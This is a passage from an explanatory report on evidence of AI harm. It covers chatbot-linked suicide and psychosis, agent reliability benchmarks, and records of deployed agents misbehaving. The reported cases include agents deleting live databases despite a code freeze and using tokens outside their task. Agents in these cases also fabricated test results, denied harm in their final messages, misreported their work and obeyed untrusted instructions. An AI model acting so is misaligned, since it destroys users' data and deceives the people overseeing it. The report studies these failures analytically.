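The cases are also unrepresentative. Participants in the Moore study volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. Lawyers choose cases with strong evidence, and journalists choose striking ones. Chatbots may also talk some people out of suicide, but that doesn't lead to lawsuits. A reader commenting on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cited a study with data from late 2021, in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. As with the reports of harm, nobody knows what these users would have done without the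 chatbot.

The number of lawsuits also means little without an estimate of how many users would die by suicide anyway. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical and it had no effect on them, about 72,000 would still die by suicide in a year. A few dozen cases are therefore not enough to show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate or that it is safe. Even a 1% increase would mean 720 more deaths a year, which national statistics would probably not reveal.

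The individual cases are still plausible. Chatbots have sometimes encouraged suicidal and violent users, and such replies have probably influenced some people who were already close to acting. The experiments on conspiracy theories show that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief in healthy volunteers within minutes. They make it more credible that chatbots can contribute to delusions, but they do not prove it, because a delusion is much more than a mistaken belief. The evidence is good enough to treat these replies as dangerous failures, but not to estimate how many people they have harmed.

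### What study could settle it

Researchers could compare the chat logs of people who have had a first psychotic episode with those of similar people who have not, using logs from before the symptoms began. If heavy validation by the chatbot was much more common among the people who fell ill, even after allowing for how much they used it and how they wrote, the case that validation contributed to the illness would be stronger. Early symptoms could still have changed what people typed and therefore what the chatbot replied.

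A randomised release would give a clearer answer. A company with a new chatbot version that it expects to be safer could give it to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else later. With users' consent, researchers could link both groups to their health records and compare hospital admissions. The trial would not deliberately make anyone's chatbot worse, but it would delay an improvement for some users, so the company would have to stop it if a clear difference appeared.

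Such a trial would have to be huge. If 25 in every 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode in a year with the safer version, and 30 with the older one, researchers would need to follow about 1.7 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had about 2,000 participants in total. OpenAI has enough users to run a trial this large, but getting consent and access to medical records on that scale would be very difficult.

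Moore and colleagues more modestly propose that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers and health authorities. This would provide more cases and some of the missing denominators. The records would also have to include ordinary conversations so that researchers could compare them with the harmful ones.

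## Tests of whether an agent behaves the same way twice

An agent that can cancel a booking or delete a file can do harm without influencing anyone's beliefs. Users need to know whether an agent that handled a request well once will do so again. Researchers test this by giving an agent the same task several times and comparing the results.

### Why one agent succeeds and then fails

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually by choosing at random among the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and when it is set to zero the model should always choose the most likely option.

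The output can vary even at a temperature of zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests a server is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and so everything it writes afterwards.

Average scores can change little between repeated runs. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for agents, reports six runs of GPT-4o mini at temperature zero on the same 1,540 questions. The number of correct answers varied by only 13. More than 13 answers may have changed, because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right in the total.

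The wording of a request can also change what an agent does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM". Tools and data can change between runs too. A database may return dates in a new format, or a website may fail to load.

Errors also compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake and a 37% chance of completing 100. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the true decline is probably less steep. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car touchscreen systems. Its developers ran six tests five times each, and three of the tests gave the same result every time. The test that needed the most steps, switching on a Wi-Fi access point deep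 in the menus, varied most. Across the tests, most of the variation came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict.

### Stable averages and unstable tasks

A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, usually produces one average score, which can stay almost constant while the results on individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same agent five times. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet its results were mixed on 16 of the 32 test cases. It passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time. *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model that would expose this kind of variation.

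*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar test, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 19.3% of attempts. It passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once, but only 12 (14%) every time. A company could truthfully advertise the 28% while its customers experienced something closer to the 14%. The amount of variation is also hard to measure. Scores varied on 25% of the 87 tasks, but in a separate round that used 50 of those tasks with the same settings, they varied on 46%.

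### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system. They divide reliability into four parts and measure them with twelve metrics, all scored from 0 to 1. The table gives one metric for each part.

| Part | Question | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
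| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Outcome consistency: the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with harmless changes? | Prompt robustness: accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration: 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
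| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance: the share of tasks on which it breaks no rule |

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks many times, and both succeed 80% of the time. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. Its success rate on each task, *p*, is either 1 or 0, and (2*p* − 1)² is 1 in both cases, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second solves each task in 80% of its attempts, so *p* is always 0.8 and its outcome consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36.

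The formula is a rescaled version of the *p*(1 − *p*) measure of variation between runs, since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). An agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0. An agent that fails every task on every run scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

An owner can plan around the steady agent's failures but not the erratic one's, as with the two chatbots that checked supplements. The erratic agent has only a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. Researchers call this probability pass^k, where *k* is the number of attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that pass^k fits what users want, because they shouldn't have to repeat a request until it works.

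The outcome-consistency score comes out too high when each task is run only a few times. Over five runs, the erratic agent will sometimes solve a task every time by luck, and that task will look perfectly consistent. With five runs per task, the agent's expected score is 0.49 instead of 0.36.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average hides rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that does something catastrophic on 1% of tasks and behaves perfectly on the rest therefore scores 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its average to about 0.85.

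The researchers recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere cannot make up for a decline in safety. Scoring safety separately solves only part of the problem, because an agent that causes a catastrophe once in every hundred tasks would still score 0.99, which looks excellent. A buyer would also need the number of severe violations, which they report for one of their two benchmarks.

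### Results for 15 models

The Princeton team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

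Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail.

Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose. The parts of reliability changed differently:

- Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The team suspects that larger models vary more because they can find more ways to solve a problem.
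- Agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but rewording an instruction still caused trouble for many of them.
- Stated confidence came to match average success more closely. On GAIA, however, it got no better at showing which particular answers were wrong.
- The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Errors in a benchmark can distort some of these scores. When the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results better, because correct answers were no longer marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain why it was low.

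The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their developers have all since released stronger models, so the results cover agents up to mid-2026 and may not apply to the best agents now.

### Whether greater ability brings reliability

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that better models will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

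The objection also has some force when accuracy is below 100%. For an average accuracy *a*, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The erratic agent is therefore as inconsistent as an agent with 80% accuracy can be, while an agent with 99% accuracy can be only slightly inconsistent.

At lower levels of ability, improvement can reduce consistency. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though it has become more useful. This may explain part of the flat trend, but it doesn't fit all of the evidence, because consistency on GAIA usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty instead of dipping at the middle level.

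### The 50% time horizon

A well-known measure of progress in agents, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in time needed by a skilled person, at which an agent is predicted to fail half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calculates it. METR estimates the human time for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.

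In May 2026, METR added a warning that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Even a model with a 16-hour horizon would be expected to fail about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person that long.

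The horizon does not show how those failures are distributed. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its outcome consistency was at least about 0.67. An agent with the same horizon that had a 50% chance of success on every attempt would score 0.

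METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at similar rates too. If so, agents are becoming more dependable on short tasks but are still inconsistent on the longer ones that people now give them.

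Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI systems can complete may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### Completing the task and doing damage

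Even an agent that succeeds every time can do harm, because most benchmarks check only whether it completed the task. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, set out to measure what they call harmful success, in which a coding agent does what the user asked but also causes damage. They built the benchmark from 200 harmless coding tasks:

1. A model slightly rewrote a task to make it vaguer or leave more to the agent's judgement. It also wrote a test for a particular kind of damage.
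2. An agent attempted the task without seeing that test.
3. If the agent completed the task and caused the damage, the researchers kept the task. If not, the model tried again, up to five times in total.
4. Two models scored the resulting 1,046 tasks for quality, and the researchers kept the best 150.

In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. The rewritten version of the task also requires that running the script again not add the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change.

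The researchers then tested four stronger agents that had played no part in building the benchmark:

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the damage | Completed it without the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

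These rates show that stronger agents repeat many of the mistakes a weaker agent made. A test of task completion misses these mistakes, and the agent with the highest completion rate also caused damage most often. The rates don't measure how often agents cause damage in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused it.

Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 tasks to be valid, meaning the request was realistic, the damage was outside what the user wanted, and the test detected it correctly. If that share holds for the whole benchmark, then even if the test recorded damage on every invalid task, the agents would still have caused damage on about half of the valid ones.

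The benchmark also counts a nuisance, such as emptying a file whose contents survive elsewhere, the same as copying login details into a backup or corrupting an unrelated table of data. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the results cannot show whether it would cause the same damage again.

*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for a wider range of unwanted behaviour in ordinary coding work. Its benchmark has about 7,400 samples based on 115 real software projects. Agents had to write code, add or delete files, and run or test functions. Software checked for some of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour by comparing files before and after the agent's work, and a language model judged the others from the logs.

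The agents used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates don't show how current products behave. The highest rate, 98.5%, was for failing to read the right files before acting. This is less serious than it sounds because it includes reading unnecessary files as well as missing important ones. A more serious failure, changing parts of the user's code or notes that should have stayed the same, happened in up to 59% of code-writing tasks.

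A success rate can leave out an agent's unrequested actions. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to run or test a function, it failed the task in only 0.5% of cases, but it created files nobody had asked for in 79% and made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup in 28%. Most of these extra files were test scripts or drafts, which are clutter more than damage. In the file-management tasks, however, it deleted files without being asked in 12% of cases. The 0.5% figure is also uncertain, because the model judging task success matched human reviewers' judgments only 72% of the time.

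The framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, had a large effect. On tasks that involved running or testing a function, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup in 5% of cases with one framework, 11% with another and 53% with a third. Restricting an agent's tools may therefore prevent some damage without changing the model.

### From benchmark to deployment

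Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can check, and the agents it tested did worse on messier ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures for real work from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of agents in the company's own research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers a model to users. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, but they suggest that an agent that succeeds on test tasks may still be unable to do most half-day jobs alone.

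Small benchmarks also cannot rule out rare failures. If an agent had no serious failures in five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 attempts, its true rate of serious failures could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or higher if attempts at the same task tend to fail together. At a rate of 2.3%, an airline that handled 10,000 requests a day would have 230 serious failures.

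Inconsistency matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews each change, but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds without supervision. The benchmarks test the agent without a reviewer, so they don't measure how many errors a person would catch or how many they would approve out of habit.

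Test results also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact system tested. If the operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool, engineers need to retest whatever the change might affect. An ordinary user may not know that anything has changed.

Monitoring deployed agents would fill many of these gaps, but only if someone records how much people use them. Ten deleted databases in a year would be a far worse record for an agent that had done 1,000 jobs than for one that had done ten million. Pan and colleagues note that reports of AI failures rarely include usage figures, so engineers can use the reports to help identify causes but not to calculate a failure rate.

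## Records of chatbots and agents that misbehaved in service

Reliability metrics describe tasks that researchers chose, but some failures come to light only after a product has real users. Records of these failures cover whatever went wrong and was noticed, and most began as a press report, a user's complaint or a company's explanation.

### Chatbots that surprised their operators

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, it was giving strange or hostile replies to some users who talked to it at length. It declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and urged him to leave his wife. GeekWire reported that the conversation unsettled Roose so much that he could not sleep afterwards.

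Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that the chatbot tended to misbehave in chats of 15 or more questions. This was because long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would talk to a search engine for entertainment. It soon limited each chat to five turns. The recorded harm is slight, mostly alarm and one night of poor sleep.

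New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The city had promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, according to The City (2024). In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that the chatbot could answer ordinary questions with illegal advice, such as that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online. The city added a warning to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice, which is hard to reconcile with its promise of trusted information.

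Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and announced a plan to shut it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Journalists proved that the chatbot gave wrong advice, but they did not prove that any business had followed it.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed in public twice in 2025. On 14 May it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation early that morning, telling Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

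In July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse about a named user. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, which had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. Under those instructions, Grok was not to fear offending people and was to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. Bing's model had copied users' tone without being instructed to. Grok's harm was also more direct than Bing's, because it abused a specific person in front of other users, though nobody has measured the effect on that person or on those who read the posts.

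All these explanations come from the operators, and outsiders could not check most of them, but they are plausible. A change to a prompt can alter thousands of replies at once, and an operator can reverse it within hours, as OpenAI partly did after its GPT-4o update. In New York, the problem was the answers themselves, and the chatbot was still online almost two years after the first reports.

### The PocketOS deletion

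On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

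| Step | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Credential problem | While working on a test copy of the software, the agent met a login mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume | Crane |
| Token | It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task | Crane. Railway confirms that the token was on the user's machine |
| Deletion | It sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the live volume at once | Both |
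| Backups | The volume's backups vanished too | Crane says the deletion wiped them. Railway says they only looked unavailable |
| Recovery | Railway restored the data from its own backups | Railway |

Crane is the only source for some of the details that made the story famous, including the claims that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent acted entirely on its own initiative. Railway also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but a hosting company sees only the command it receives, not the conversation that led to it. The agent's full log would show whether anyone gave that instruction.

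Both sides agree that the token had far too much power. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says he did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which one to choose. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane as admitting his own mistake, "having a production key on our computer".

The deletion was immediate because the agent used Railway's programming interface. A person who deleted the volume through the company's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the programming interface were permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

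The damage was serious but temporary. On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PC Gamer reports that Railway recovered newer data after several days.

Some later summaries leave out the recovery. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry written by software for the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery. Counting permanent losses from such entries would give too high a figure.

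### Replit and a professor's notes

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that the agent also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

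Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so the user's account is not the only evidence for it. The company separated development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

People who don't write software have since begun using agents. On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got them back only because Dropbox, which Claude could not reach, had kept earlier versions.

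### Why a confession does not reveal a motive

All three agents wrote apologies. The PocketOS agent told Crane that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and broken every principle it had been given, which Crane treats as the agent's testimony against itself. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude blamed its own carelessness.

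A language model answers "Why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by producing text that fits the conversation. By then the conversation contains the deletion, the broken rules and an angry user, so an apology that lists the broken rules fits, regardless of what caused the deletion. Live Science suggests that sycophancy may contribute, because a model that tends to agree with users will also tend to accept their accusations. The model can reread what it did, but this doesn't give it a reliable record of the calculation behind its choice.

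Agents' accounts of plain facts are also unreliable. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents in simulation and used software to check what the agents had done. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and one version of GPT-5.6 did so in 18 of 49.

A better way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the agent again. Researchers recreated the Replit case with software tests that used the live database, so an agent that ran them to check its work would wipe the records. Agents did this in about half the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, none of the 15 runs lost any records. The shared database was therefore enough to cause the deletion, without anything like panic. This doesn't prove what happened in Lemkin's case, since the researchers could not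 see Replit's logs. Two commercial coding agents also avoided the mistake in all three of their attempts and asked for permission instead.

Wang and colleagues then took 208 harmful runs and went back to the first harmful step in each. They had the same model redo that step five times for each small edit to its input. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. They found a cause in 118 runs. Most often, the task had called for the harmful step or the agent had no information about the danger. In 42 other runs, the model kept taking the harmful step even when directly warned. Only 14 were slips that the model seldom repeated.

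A confession can still help an investigator decide what to look up. Crane, for example, could check whether the agent had read Railway's documentation, using the log rather than the confession as evidence.

### A catalogue of 199 incidents

The rebuilt cases came from a larger catalogue. Wang and colleagues used language models to search for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and to check each against the most detailed source they could open. Of the 253 they found, 76 needed corrections and two conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

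The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an agent's action caused harm or served an attacker. Only 13 of the incidents reported in 2025 had no attacker, but between January and October 2026 there were 77. Incidents with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59. The catalogue gives each incident one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision:

| Root cause | What the agent did | Incidents |
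|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Obeyed text in a web page, email or other outside content | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a drastic step that would normally need someone's approval | 27 |
| Goal overreach | Went outside its task to reach its goal | 27 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong file, database, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | Used a tool that was malicious or had changed since its approval | 21 |
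| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 |
| Fabrication | Stated something false that someone relied on | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Turned a small error into a large one while trying to fix it | 2 |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion or pressure in conversation | 1 |

Only 72 of the incidents caused harm in the wild, so the total is a poor measure of how often people were hurt. Of the others, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 come from companies' own evaluations, and ten come from reports on attack campaigns. Among the 72 that caused harm, 62 had no attacker, the leading causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), and the most common harm was lost data (32).

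Open disobedience was the main cause in only seven of the 72 cases. In many of the others, the agent was doing its job and missed an ordinary hazard. One assistant, built on a tool called OpenClaw, was told only to suggest which emails to delete. The software shortened the conversation to save space, this removed the instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

Language models also assigned the causes. Another model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels and chose the same cause for 55 of them, so small differences in the table mean little.

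Many of the failures can still happen. In recreated incidents without an attacker, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of runs, compared with 1% or less after the researchers removed the hazard. Those models are no longer the newest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 recreated incidents it could attempt, some of which involved attackers, compared with 15% to 35% for the others. These rates do not apply to everyday use because every run placed the agent in a situation that had already gone wrong for somebody.

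### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. They left out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs.

They measured the effects in 207 of the reports (158 with confirmed harm and 49 that demonstrated an attack). Overwriting was the most common problem (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). Overwriting can be harder to notice than a wiped disk because the file is still there, and it gets less attention. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

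Among cases where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. The user lost everything affected in 23% and part of it in 17%. The damage took substantial effort to repair in another 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. The agent usually gave no warning. Among cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%.

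Some failures came from tiny mistakes. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" (a single tilde) but deleted the user's home folder instead, because many systems also use that symbol for the home folder.

Zhong and colleagues traced 168 of the 290 reports partly to the model and 218 partly to the software around it, with some reports counted in both groups. These counts somewhat exaggerate the software's share of real accidents, because 83 of the reports describe a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The PocketOS case still fits the overall pattern, since a safer token or a delayed deletion would have limited the damage whatever the model did.

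### Ordinary coding sessions

Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing dramatic happened. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions that programmers had shared from 1,639 software projects, looking for moments when the user corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extracted possible episodes of what the researchers call misalignment, with quotations as evidence.
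2. A second pass removed episodes that the evidence did not support, which cut 29,896 to 16,118. In a sample of 200 of those that remained, human experts judged 93% to be genuine.
3. The model then labelled the form, cause and cost of each episode.

In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. A typical case might be an agent that says a feature works when the user can see that it doesn't. Another 8.44% did easily reversible damage to a system, such as breaking a build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. In another, an agent finalised a software release without permission.

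Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, far more often than one might expect from the incident catalogue. They misreported their own work in 23%. Most of these failures did little damage because someone was watching. Of the 1,504 episodes with a logged resolution, 91% were fixed by the agent only after the user objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself.

The figure of 11 is uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample of 100, and changing a few labels among the 16,118 episodes could halve or double it. The method also misses any damage that the user did not mention in the chat. One of the two sources of sessions saves its logs inside the project folder, so an agent that wiped the whole folder could also have destroyed the record. The programmers had chosen to make their sessions public, and those who work on confidential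 systems may have more to lose.

### Severe cases and everyday rates

Permanent or hard-to-repair damage was far more common in the file reports than in the coding sessions. In the file reports, the damage was permanent or took substantial effort to repair in 69% of the cases with a known outcome. In the coding sessions, only 11 of the 1,372 episodes that damaged a system (0.8%) were hard to reverse.

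Selective reporting could explain most of the gap. If people were about 275 times as likely to report a serious loss in public as an easily reversed one, 11 serious cases and 1,361 minor ones would lead to public reports that were 69% serious. Such a large ratio is plausible because hardly anyone writes a public complaint about a mistake they undid with one command. Different definitions must also explain part of the gap, since the file study includes leaked passwords and demonstrated attacks.

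A low rate of serious damage can still add up to many cases. Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. At that rate, a million similar sessions a day would produce more than 500 cases daily.

Incidents without an attacker rose from about one a month in 2025 to nearly eight a month in 2026, but the reason for the rise is unclear. If people used agents seven times as much in 2026, each use would be about as risky as before. Journalists may also have become quicker to report such incidents, and companies published more of their own test failures. Nearly a third of the catalogue's 90 incidents without an attacker happened in evaluations or demonstrations, not in ordinary use.

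Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring how the rate of misbehavior changed over time. Misalignment episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so agents may have caused less trouble per request even as the number of public incidents grew. But cases where agents broke instructions or falsely reported progress made up a growing share of the remaining episodes.

When agents worked through a command line, where users tend to hand over larger jobs, 39% of the damage reached the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% when they worked inside a code editor. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison cannot show that the command line itself caused the difference. But it suggests that there could be more serious accidents even as everyday mistakes become less frequent, if users delegate larger jobs and check less of the work.

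## Tests of warnings and labels against persuasion

People may never realise that a chatbot has talked them into something, like most of the shoppers in the e-book experiment, whereas they usually find out when an agent has lost one of their files. An on-screen warning or label is easy to add because it needs no change to the model, and it lets users continue the conversation. In 2026 researchers published tests of several kinds of warnings and labels. The results ranged from no measurable effect to a reduction of more than three-quarters.

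### Labels that identify the author as AI

The simplest label says that the author is an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). One group read that an "expert AI model" had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third read nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about two points either way. Almost 95%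 of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so few could have overlooked it. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and a plainer label might reduce persuasion slightly more.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a plainer label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies using the fact-heavy instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues. Before the chat, one group spent at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were about to talk to "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner repeated the point throughout the chat. This group's opinions moved 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for people who saw no label.

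The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

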